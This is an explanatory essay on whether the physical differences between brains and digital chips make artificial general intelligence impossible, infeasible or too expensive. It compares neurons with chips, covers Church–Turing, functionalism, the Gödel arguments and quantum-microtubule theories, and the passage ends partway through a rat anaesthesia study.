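# Whether differences between brains and computers make artificial intelligence infeasible or too expensive

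## What the question asks, and how brains and computers differ

Brains consist of living cells that exchange electrical pulses and chemicals. Digital computers run on silicon chips, which store and change patterns of voltage. Philosophers call the material and machinery that carry out a process its substrate, and they have argued for more than sixty years about whether minds depend on their substrate. Substrate independence is the view that a mental ability depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of, so silicon with the right organisation would have the ability too.

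Several companies are now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can do. The chips they use need a great deal of electricity, while a human brain runs on less than 20 watts. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers conclude from differences like this that digital AGI will never exist, or that nobody will be able to afford it. Most people who forecast AI progress think it matters little what an intelligent system is made of.

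### Impossible, infeasible or too expensive

Doubts about digital AGI come in three strengths, which people often confuse. The strongest is that computers cannot do some things brains do, however large or fast they become. A single machine with the disputed ability would refute this, whatever it cost to run.

A more moderate doubt is that a computer could do it in principle, but only with energy, materials or time that nobody will have. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives the example of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers: one could run Microsoft Word in principle, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. How firmly we can rule out a computation on these grounds depends on the size of the shortfall. An invention might help if the computation needs ten times the electricity that companies can buy today, but no plausible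 invention would make it feasible if it needs a planet-sized machine and all the sun's energy for a billion years. Chirimuuta leaves open which of these is closer to the truth for a digital version of the brain's workings, and sets aside speculation about breakthroughs that would change the answer.

The mildest doubt is that a computer could do the work at a price somebody could pay, but a human worker would do it for less. Whether this is true depends on wages and on the cost of chips and power, so the answer can change within a few years.

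Evidence for one of these claims often has no bearing on another. A sound proof that brains do something no algorithm can do would make energy figures irrelevant. Energy figures can be evidence that a machine is unaffordable, but not that it is impossible. Anyone who predicts that AGI will cost more than people do accepts that it can exist.

### Tasks, emulation and experience

"What brains do" is also ambiguous. On the most modest reading, it means the tasks brains can perform. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs, regardless of how the system gets from one to the other. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour.

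Emulation goes further by reproducing a brain's workings part by part. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described levels of emulation ranging from whole populations of neurons down to the random behaviour of single molecules. *Duplicating the Brain*, a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating it. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes.

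If a computer can emulate the brain affordably, it can also do the brain's tasks affordably. The tasks might still be affordable even if emulation is not, because a machine might do them in some cheaper way of its own. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have seen just one. You know that the number of bricks in the old bridge is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

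Conscious experience is a separate matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path. Such views don't directly limit which tasks a computer can do or at what price, though Seth allows that some forms of intelligence might need consciousness in practice. The dispute over whether AI is feasible and affordable is about tasks and, where emulation affects cost, about emulation.

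Not every participant separates these. Chirimuuta defines human-like AGI as a machine that has all human capacities, "including consciousness and understanding", and gets them by approximating the brain's algorithms on digital hardware. She accepts that artificial neural networks may already have an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. So a machine that did every office job without working like a brain would not contradict her conclusion, although most forecasters and employers would consider the question settled.

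### The four positions

- Most forecasters hold that the substrate matters little: AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that brains prove human-level intelligence physically possible and that machines have advantages brains lack.
- The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose hold that minds do something no digital computer can do, and argue for this from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.
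- Chirimuuta holds that only living tissue can supply the brain's abilities at a feasible cost, because evolution made brains efficient by exploiting the particular properties of their cells.
- Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, hold that AGI is possible and even likely, but will probably cost more than human workers for at least two decades: if researchers solve the software problems, they see a 16% chance that running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent by 2043.

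### How a neuron works

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that sends them. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms inside the cell different from those outside, which creates a small voltage across the membrane. A signal from another neuron opens channels in the membrane, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage shifts. Some inputs make the cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely.

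These shifts add up. If they push the voltage past a threshold, more channels open and the voltage briefly jumps, producing the spike. The spike travels down the axon to its endings, where calcium rushes in and can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, which opens channels there and starts the process again. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse.

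Synapses differ in strength. Modellers usually represent a synapse's strength as a single number, the synaptic weight, which is how far one spike moves the voltage of the receiving cell. Weights change with the past activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse, and this is a large part of how brains learn. Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones.

Carlsmith lists much that this textbook account omits. Neurons also release gases such as nitric oxide, which pass through cell membranes, and chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of cells. Some neurons are joined by direct electrical contacts. The brain's non-neuronal cells, long thought only to maintain the brain, may take part in processing too. The simplest models leave all of this out. One of them, the point neuron, is a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold.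 The artificial neural networks behind current AI consist of units about as simple. One of the main disputes is whether this simplification loses anything a machine needs.

The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than textbooks suggest. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that this small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a second study, of five older women, suggests 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for questions of cost, because the highest figure is less than twice the lowest. Synapses are more numerous and harder to count. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* puts the average at about 7,000 per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health*, a biological review,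 gives at least 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain (a hundred trillion to a quadrillion). According to the same review, each synapse may have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which amounts to 4.7 bits of information.

### How a digital chip works

The basic part of a chip is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. Engineers let one range of voltages stand for 0 and another for 1, and design the chip so that nothing else about the material affects the result. Chirimuuta points out that this takes extra resources. For instance, fans and other cooling systems have to keep heat from disturbing the voltages. Transistors combine into circuits that add and multiply, and a clock ticking around two billion times a second keeps the circuits in step.

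Because only the 0s and 1s count, the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth, borrowing a term from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, calls such computation "immortal" because the software outlives any particular piece of hardware. If brains compute at all, Seth argues, their computations are probably "mortal", meaning inseparable from the tissue that performs them. Immortality uses energy because the machine must keep correcting errors. But it also saves money on training, which a comparison of watts leaves out. A company pays once to train a model, meaning to adjust its parameters on data, and can then copy it to as many chips as it likes, whereas every human worker has to learn from the beginning. Running the copies, which engineers call inference, still costs money.

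The usual measure of a chip's arithmetic speed is FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.2. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its current Rubin chip at 35 quadrillion FLOP/s for very coarse 4-bit numbers and 33 trillion for precise 64-bit ones. The first figure is about a thousand times the second, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the precision. Carlsmith applies the measure to brains by asking how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same tasks, which does not imply that neurons do decimal arithmetic.

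Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from memory per second, often limits a chip more than arithmetic does. A model's weights are stored in memory stacks next to the arithmetic units, and the chip has to fetch them before it can use them. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of this memory and, by NVIDIA's specifications, can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes 15 milliseconds. In the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number, the arithmetic units could perform about 400 16-bit operations. Most of the units are therefore idle unless a program uses each number hundreds of times. NVIDIA's engineers describe memory as the fundamental constraint when a language model is generating text.

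Fetching also uses far more energy than calculating. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a study of brain-inspired networks, cites figures showing that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Brains use energy to communicate too, but they do not have to fetch weights from a separate store before every step, because the synapse that holds a weight is also where the signal arrives.

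### The two side by side

The chip figures below are for Rubin, except the rate and speed, which are for modern hardware in general. The power rating is partly unofficial. NVIDIA first announced 1.8 kilowatts, and analysts later reported 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

| | Human brain | Digital chip | Sources |
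| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 61–99 billion neurons | 336 billion transistors | Goriely; NVIDIA |
| Connections | 10^14–10^15 synapses | A model's connections are numbers in memory | *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* |
| Signalling rate | At most hundreds of spikes a second | About 2 billion clock ticks a second | AI Impacts |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second over optical links | AI Impacts |
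| Power | About 17 watts | 1,800–2,300 watts | Chirimuuta; Tom's Hardware |
| Precision | Perhaps 4.7 bits per synapse | 4 to 64 bits, as the programmer chooses | *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health*; NVIDIA |
| Place of memory | Together with processing | Separate stacks beside the arithmetic units | Carlsmith; NVIDIA |
| Copying the contents | No practical method | Easy and exact | AI Impacts |

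Some of these rows can mislead. A transistor is a switch and a neuron is a living cell with thousands of inputs, so we can learn almost nothing from the chip having more units. The chip's signalling rate is about ten million times higher, but the brain makes up for some of that gap by using an enormous number of synapses at once.

The brain can store more than a single chip. At 4.7 bits per synapse, *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* estimates that the whole brain holds 58 to 580 terabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly 200 to 2,000 Rubin chips. Emulating a brain synapse by synapse would require that much memory, but a machine that does the same work with fewer stored numbers might need less.

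Critics of digital AI cite the power row most. One Rubin chip draws over a hundred times as much power as a brain. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison in which a whole computing cluster, at 2 megawatts, uses "up to six orders of magnitude" more than the brain's 17 watts, but the ratio is about 118,000, or just over five orders of magnitude. A brain also needs a body, and *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* puts the brain's share of the body's baseline energy at up to 20%. A resting person therefore uses at least 85 watts, which reduces the gap between person and chip to a factor of between 20 and 30. That ratio compares one person with one chip, but one chip may not do one person's work. It might serve many users at once, or a large model might need dozens of chips to run. Calculating the energy used per task also requires knowing how much computing the task takes, and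 published estimates of how much computing the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude.

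## Why forecasters usually assume the substrate does not matter

Forecasters know that a chip draws far more power than a brain. Few think this settles whether AI will do people's work, because they assume that some computer program can do the brain's tasks at an affordable cost. They seldom argue for this assumption at length. The reasons for it come mostly from mathematics and the philosophy of mind, and they support weaker conclusions than people often suppose.

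### Turing's universal machine

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. It was an idealised model of a clerk calculating with paper and pencil. Turing proved that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can do the work of any other Turing machine if they have a coded description of it. Modern computers follow the same plan, so one computer can do many different jobs.

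The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that leads to the result in a finite number of steps, and that somebody could follow using only paper and pencil, without any insight. Logicians have little doubt about the thesis, because several of them defined effective methods in quite different ways and every definition turned out to give the same set of functions.

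It is tempting to conclude that a computer can do whatever a brain does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved his universal machine could compute anything that any computer of any design can. John Searle, a well-known critic of AI, thought it followed trivially from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, was astonished to find a similar claim in an encyclopedia entry published under his own name, as he recounts in The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*

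The conclusion doesn't follow, because the thesis only covers what people can do by rote, and brains may not work by rote. Turing showed that no Turing machine can compute certain functions, such as the halting function, which gives 1 for a program that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs forever. If the brain's workings involved a function like that, no digital computer could simulate them exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need such functions.

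### The physical version of the thesis

Extending the argument from clerks to brains requires a claim about physics. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed one in 1985. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir combine the two into the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the claim is true, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate a brain's behaviour as closely as anyone liked, and the strongest doubt about digital AGI would be mistaken.

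Theorists have proposed possible exceptions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard wave equation could start from a computable state and evolve in a way no Turing machine can calculate, though nobody knows whether the required starting state can occur in nature. István Németi and colleagues designed a machine that would use a rotating black hole to compute the halting function. An ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs for ever, while an observer flies towards the black hole. Gravity slows the observer's clock so much relative to clocks on Earth that the computer's endless run takes a finite time by the observer's clock.

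None of this resembles anything known to happen in a brain. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" against even a stronger version of the physical claim, but they think it is too early to call any version true. A forecaster can reasonably assume that the physical claim holds. Anyone who assumes otherwise needs a specific reason to think brains are an exception, and Lucas and Penrose believe they have one.

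A bigger gap is that the physical thesis puts no limit on a simulation's running time, which could exceed the age of the universe. Computer scientists have a version that does limit it, the extended Church–Turing thesis. Under this version, an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can simulate any reasonable computing device in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the device's own running time. But this still allows extremely slow simulations. If a simulation squares the number of steps, a job that takes the original device a billion steps takes the computer a billion billion. Quantum computers may also be an exception, because Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds the prime factors of large numbers much faster than any known method for ordinary computers.

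### Functionalism

Even if a computer simulated a brain, people could still debate whether it had a mind or only imitated one. Functionalists think a state is a pain or a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a desire for it to stop. On this view, anything with such a state is in pain, including a robot.

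The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed an early version of functionalism in the 1960s, modelled on Turing's machines. It describes a system with a table that lists, for each internal state and sensory input, how likely the system is to enter each state and produce each movement. Two systems that fit the same table have the same functional organisation, even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon.

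Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, supported this view with the example of the octopus. If pain is a chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state when they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. The theory must also hold for every other psychological state, so it fails if, for example, hunger has a different physical basis in octopuses than in mammals. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one state differs in this way, though he conceded that evolution can produce the same structure twice, as it did with the eyes of octopuses and mammals. He offered functionalism as an empirical hypothesis, and by 1988 he had come to doubt his own version of it.

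The octopus example offers limited support for AI because octopuses have neurons too. At most, it shows that mental states don't depend on the particular chemistry and anatomy of a mammal's brain. It doesn't show whether silicon could implement the right machine table, or how much the electricity would cost. A functionalist can still agree with Chirimuuta that only living tissue could implement it at a feasible cost.

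### Replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument that silicon could do what neurons do is a thought experiment, which philosophers have discussed in various forms since at least 1980. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines a surgeon replacing one of a person's neurons with a chip that does exactly the same job. Converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes a response, and other converters turn the response back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. The surgeon then replaces the neuron next to it. The two chips can communicate digitally, so the converters between them can be removed. Eventually the whole brain is silicon, and the person's behaviour has never changed.

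Chalmers uses this thought experiment to argue that the silicon brain at the end would probably be conscious, though he doesn't consider the argument a proof. If that brain felt nothing, then experience either vanished all at once, when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, or faded gradually. In the first case, swapping a single cell could switch a whole field of experience on and off. In the second, somebody halfway through the process could exclaim at the bright red uniforms at a basketball game while seeing only a faded pink. This person would be thinking rationally and yet be wrong about everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe.

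If we only care about which tasks a machine can do, we don't need the fading qualia argument. Chips that affect their neighbours exactly as neurons did will produce the same behaviour, more or less by definition. The remaining question is whether anyone could make such a chip, and Chalmers simply supposes that someone could. The Splintered Mind, a philosophy blog, separates the premise that something made of a different material could be functionally equivalent to you from the premise that it would be conscious. The fading qualia argument supports only the second. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is even compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could have the necessary organisation.

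So the thought experiment shouldn't persuade a critic who thinks only neurons can do what neurons do. But it also requires much more than AI does. The chip has to work inside a living brain and respond to every chemical that matters to the cells around it, and an AI that writes software doesn't have to do either.

### What philosophers and neuroscientists believe

Surveys of experts have mostly covered consciousness rather than the ability to perform tasks. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to a blogger's summary, SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 39% thought some future AI systems would be conscious, and 3% thought the systems of the time already were. Bourget and Chalmers also asked about uploading, which means copying a person's mind to a computer and destroying the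 brain in the process. Only 27% thought the person would survive, while 54% thought it would kill them.

Specialists in the subject are more confident. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that a computer could in principle have subjective experience. People who choose to study digital minds are presumably more likely than most to think they are possible, so I would not read this as the view of scientists in general.

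Both surveys probably understate how many experts share the forecasters' assumption that computers could do the brain's tasks, because someone can doubt that a computer will ever feel anything and still expect it to do accounting.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how brains store memories. Of these, 70.5% agreed that the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of the synapses mainly maintain long-term memories. A computer could store both as numbers. But the respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or at what scale, so their answers do not specify what a brain emulation would need to copy.

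### The assumption at work in forecasts

Carlsmith assumes in the first sentence of his study that a powerful enough computer could in principle do every cognitive task the brain does. The assumption is fairly modest, since he excludes tasks specific to the brain's biological material. The rest of the study is about how powerful that computer has to be.

He also warns that having enough computing power would not mean having the AI soon, because someone still has to create the software. In machine learning, training a model takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

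AI Impacts does argue for the assumption, in ten steps. Its conclusion is about "superhuman" AI, meaning a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some.

The argument starts from the existence of brains, which shows that physics allows human-level intelligence. AI Impacts uses the whole human population as its example, rather than a single brain, because nobody is good at every job. If a brain only has room for the knowledge of one career, a machine that could do any career would have to store much more, and might cost more too. AI Impacts counts the cost of a task as what it costs to employ the person who does it.

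The second step is that brains are probably not close to the limits of intelligence. There is plenty of room to improve on how people play Go, though not much on how they choose lunch from a menu, and they can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Even at the simple tasks, a machine might be faster or cheaper. The third step is that machines avoid some of the constraints on brains, which had to run on little energy and fit in a head small enough for birth. The fourth step, which AI Impacts infers from the first three, is that minds more capable than ours are physically possible.

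The fifth step, from possible to feasible, is the most delicate. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls. The exact movement of the water over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. They could fail in two ways. They might be unable to turn "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into a usable description of where the water should go. Or they might have the description but be unable to carry it out, because it needs impossibly fine control or because tiny errors grow until the water goes somewhere else. A hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, is another example of the first problem, because finding an input that produces a given code can be intractable.

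AI Impacts says that these problems don't appear to apply to superhuman intelligence, but barely explains why. The Niagara example seems easy to answer, because it requires one particular pattern of water, whereas many different machines would count as superhuman AI. The hash function is more worrying, because you can check a proposed input instantly and still have no practical way to find one. Similarly, it might be easy to recognise a program that does a lawyer's job but very hard to find it. Training is a way of searching for such programs, and we can only learn how well it works by trying it.

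The first five steps also provide little evidence about digital computers. Brains show what living tissue can do, and as AI Impacts notes, people's ability to produce new brains by having children doesn't show that they can build a different kind of intelligent system. The sixth step is that AI already did many human-like tasks to some standard in 2022, such as recognising images and writing, so it would be somewhat surprising if reaching human level required completely different methods. AI Impacts treated this as weak support, but it is much stronger now that AI does so much more.

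The seventh step is the conclusion that superhuman AI is very likely feasible. According to the last three, it would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, its creators could keep a good part of this value, and somebody will therefore probably build it. AI Impacts is less sure about the incentives, because legal or social consequences might outweigh the profits. The eighth step also depends on the AI doing most human work better or more cheaply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would object to this, since they accept that AGI is possible but expect it to cost more than workers for decades.

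### A strong assumption and a weak one

The strong version of the claim that the substrate doesn't matter is that the same computation runs equally well on any material. This is hard to defend. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that some learning methods modelled on the brain compete poorly on digital chips, but could be much faster and cheaper on hardware whose physics performs the computation directly.

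The weak version of this assumption is that people can find, and afford to run, some program that does the same tasks as the brain, even if it does them in a completely different way. Forecasts of AI's effects on work depend only on this version. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov.

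Computer scientists make a similar distinction. Copeland and Shagrir explain that computability concerns whether a Turing machine can produce the same outputs as another system from the same inputs, even if it uses an entirely different algorithm. A slime mould can find its way around by extending parts of its body, but a Turing machine's lack of a body does not settle whether it can produce the same outputs.

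This is why many objections to the strong version don't refute the weak one. A neuron's computing may be inseparable from its chemistry, as Seth suspects, and a digital emulation of a whole brain might need a power station to run it. Either would be a good reason not to build AI by copying neurons, but a program might still be able to do a tax return for less than an accountant charges.

The weak version could still be false. It would fail for any tasks that people can do but no algorithm can, if any exist. It would also fail if the brain's method were the only affordable one, because every objection to copying the brain would then be an objection to AI. People might also never find a suitable program, even if one exists. The answer may differ between tasks, so success at chess is limited evidence about nursing. Turing's and Putnam's arguments can't settle any of this for forecasters, because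 the concepts of universal machines and functional states don't include costs. The best evidence for the weak version is a machine that does the task, together with a record of what it costs to run.

### What digital hardware has going for it

Some forecasters go further and think silicon is the better material. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's summary of a list of its advantages by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The list includes faster signals and greater size, since a supercomputer can fill a warehouse but a brain has to fit in a skull and run on energy from food. Brains also tire after hours, deteriorate after decades, and have to contain their own repair machinery. Engineers can edit and duplicate an artificial system far more easily than a brain.

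These advantages are real, but some are less useful than they sound. Using a warehouse of chips to do one person's job would be very expensive. Engineers can change any number in a neural network, but they have to know which ones to change.

Copying may be the most important advantage, because it lets machines share what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton argued this in a 2023 lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarised in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Exact copying requires more energy and precise manufacturing. Hinton considers an alternative, very low-power analogue hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages instead of 0s and 1s. Each device would learn to use its own quirks, so what it learned would die with it. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, the term Seth borrowed.

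The quirks come from small variations in manufacturing. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* notes that a network can learn to work around them, but its connection strengths would then be of little use in a device with different flaws. Much as in human education, passing on the network's knowledge would mean training a new device to imitate the old one's outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

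Digital copies can skip this. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different data and calculate how their weights should change. The computers then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each benefits from all the data. In a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said this makes digital models millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. He also thinks that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, scales much better than any learning method yet found for analogue hardware.

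Hinton agrees with the critics that the material affects energy use, and that computing the way the brain does could be far cheaper to run. He still expects digital machines to prevail, because they are better at acquiring knowledge. They would also be cheaper overall only if training a model just once saves more than the extra electricity for all its copies costs.

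## The case that brains do something no computer can

Cheap copying is useful only if a digital machine can do the work. Some critics think the brain does something no program can reproduce. Their arguments draw on mathematical logic, the continuous quantities in the brain, and the complexity of living things.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any sound formal system covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof, and it is sound if it proves only true statements. For any such system, Gödel showed how to write a sentence about whole numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved this sentence, the sentence would be false, and a sound system proves nothing false. So the system cannot prove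 the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

John Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computer program that produces mathematical proofs amounts to a formal system.
2. If the system is sound, Gödel's method yields a true sentence that it cannot prove.
3. A mathematician who knows that the system is sound can see that the sentence is true.
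4. So no program that mathematicians could know to be sound accounts for everything they can know.
5. Mathematical understanding is therefore not the running of a program at all.
6. Computers can simulate the known laws of physics, so the brain must use some process that those laws leave out.

Penrose's main conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) is that human mathematicians don't find out what is true by a method they could know to be sound. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes this conclusion, which is close to step 4. Step 5 goes further, because Penrose's conclusion leaves open the possibility that mathematicians follow an unsound method, or a sound one that they can't know is sound.

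Turing had already suggested the first of these ways out, according to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022). Gödel's theorem only limits consistent systems, which never prove both a statement and its opposite. Nobody knows that people are consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system on axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Penrose answers that mathematicians can recognise and correct such mistakes, and that the argument is about the reasoning they would still accept after checking. But they would have to know that this corrected reasoning is consistent, and Frege's case shows that a mathematician can be wrong about that.

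A mathematician who doesn't know that the system is consistent has no advantage over the machine. The mathematician can prove only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and ordinary formal systems can prove this conditional statement too. Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument.

The second way out is that the brain follows sound rules that are too complicated for anyone to understand. To write down the Gödel sentence for a brain, you would need a complete description of how it works. *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, a 1995 reply to Penrose, points out that Gödel's result concerns what follows from rules that mathematicians know. A superhuman mind that understood the brain's rules could find a truth that can't be proved from them, but the brain's owner might not be able to.

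Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem. As *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts, he believed that human thought is superior to any machine. But in a 1951 lecture he left open the possibility that the mind, at least in pure mathematics, is equivalent to a finite machine that can't fully understand its own workings. In that case there would be mathematical problems that people can never solve, which may be disappointing but isn't absurd.

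The logician Peter Koellner examined Penrose's later, more careful versions of the argument and found problems that are probably impossible to resolve, even assuming that human reasoning is sound. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a review of the debate, attributes all arguments of this kind to misreadings of the theorem. The logical argument therefore gives little reason to look for exotic physics in the brain, though such physics could still exist there.

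### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose needs physics that no computer can simulate, and ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide it. A quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a Turing machine, but a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, given enough time. Penrose therefore proposed a change to quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being in two different places. Penrose suggests that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one state after a time *t* = ħ/*E*. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and *E* is the energy needed to pull the mass in one position away from the mass in the other, against their gravitational attraction. Superpositions that involve more mass collapse sooner. He also supposes that no algorithm can calculate which state results.

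Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed that this could happen in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that serve as scaffolding inside cells. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can take more than one shape. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that in the 1996 version the superposition lasted 25 milliseconds and involved about 20 billion tubulins. Since 2014 the theory has also allowed collapses after only a ten-millionth of a second, involving about 10^15 tubulins.

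Brains are warm and wet, which makes quantum superpositions hard to sustain. When a particle from the surroundings bounces off something in a superposition, it carries away information about where that thing is, and the superposition is lost. This is called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long it would take for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside the cell membrane, in places about 10 nanometres apart. One collision is enough to settle where an ion is, and each ion has one about every 10^-14 seconds, so the first collision among a million ions would come after about 10^-20 seconds.

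Tegmark calculated that a quantum superposition of a kink of electric charge travelling along a microtubule would last 10^-13 seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is at least ten billion times longer. Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system, so nothing is fundamentally wrong with simulating it as an ordinary neural network.

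In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark hadn't modelled their theory, Orch OR. They agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but said that such superpositions play no part in Orch OR. Tegmark had assumed that the two positions in the microtubule were at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR the separation is about the width of an atomic nucleus, some seven orders of magnitude smaller. They also replaced Tegmark's net charge with tubulin's actual distribution of charge, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They added that by Tegmark's formula quantum states should decay faster in the cold, whereas in experiments they last longer.

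The corrected figure was still over a hundred times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suggested that a gel of another protein, actin, surrounds the microtubules and keeps the nearby water orderly, which would lengthen the time to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. The later version of the theory doesn't need the gel, because it requires only 10^-7 seconds. Tegmark's number therefore doesn't decisively refute Orch OR. But a calculation showing that a quantum state is possible is not evidence that one exists, and the estimates range over twelve orders of magnitude depending on the assumptions. Echternach (2026), who is sympathetic to the idea, argues in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* that the decoherence times in microtubules need to be measured directly.

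### Experiments with anaesthetics

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, and that drugs that stabilise microtubules should delay the anaesthetics' effect. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues tested the second prediction on eight male rats. They timed how long each rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane before losing its righting reflex, the ability to turn over and stand when placed on its back. After an injection of the stabiliser epothilone B, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex.

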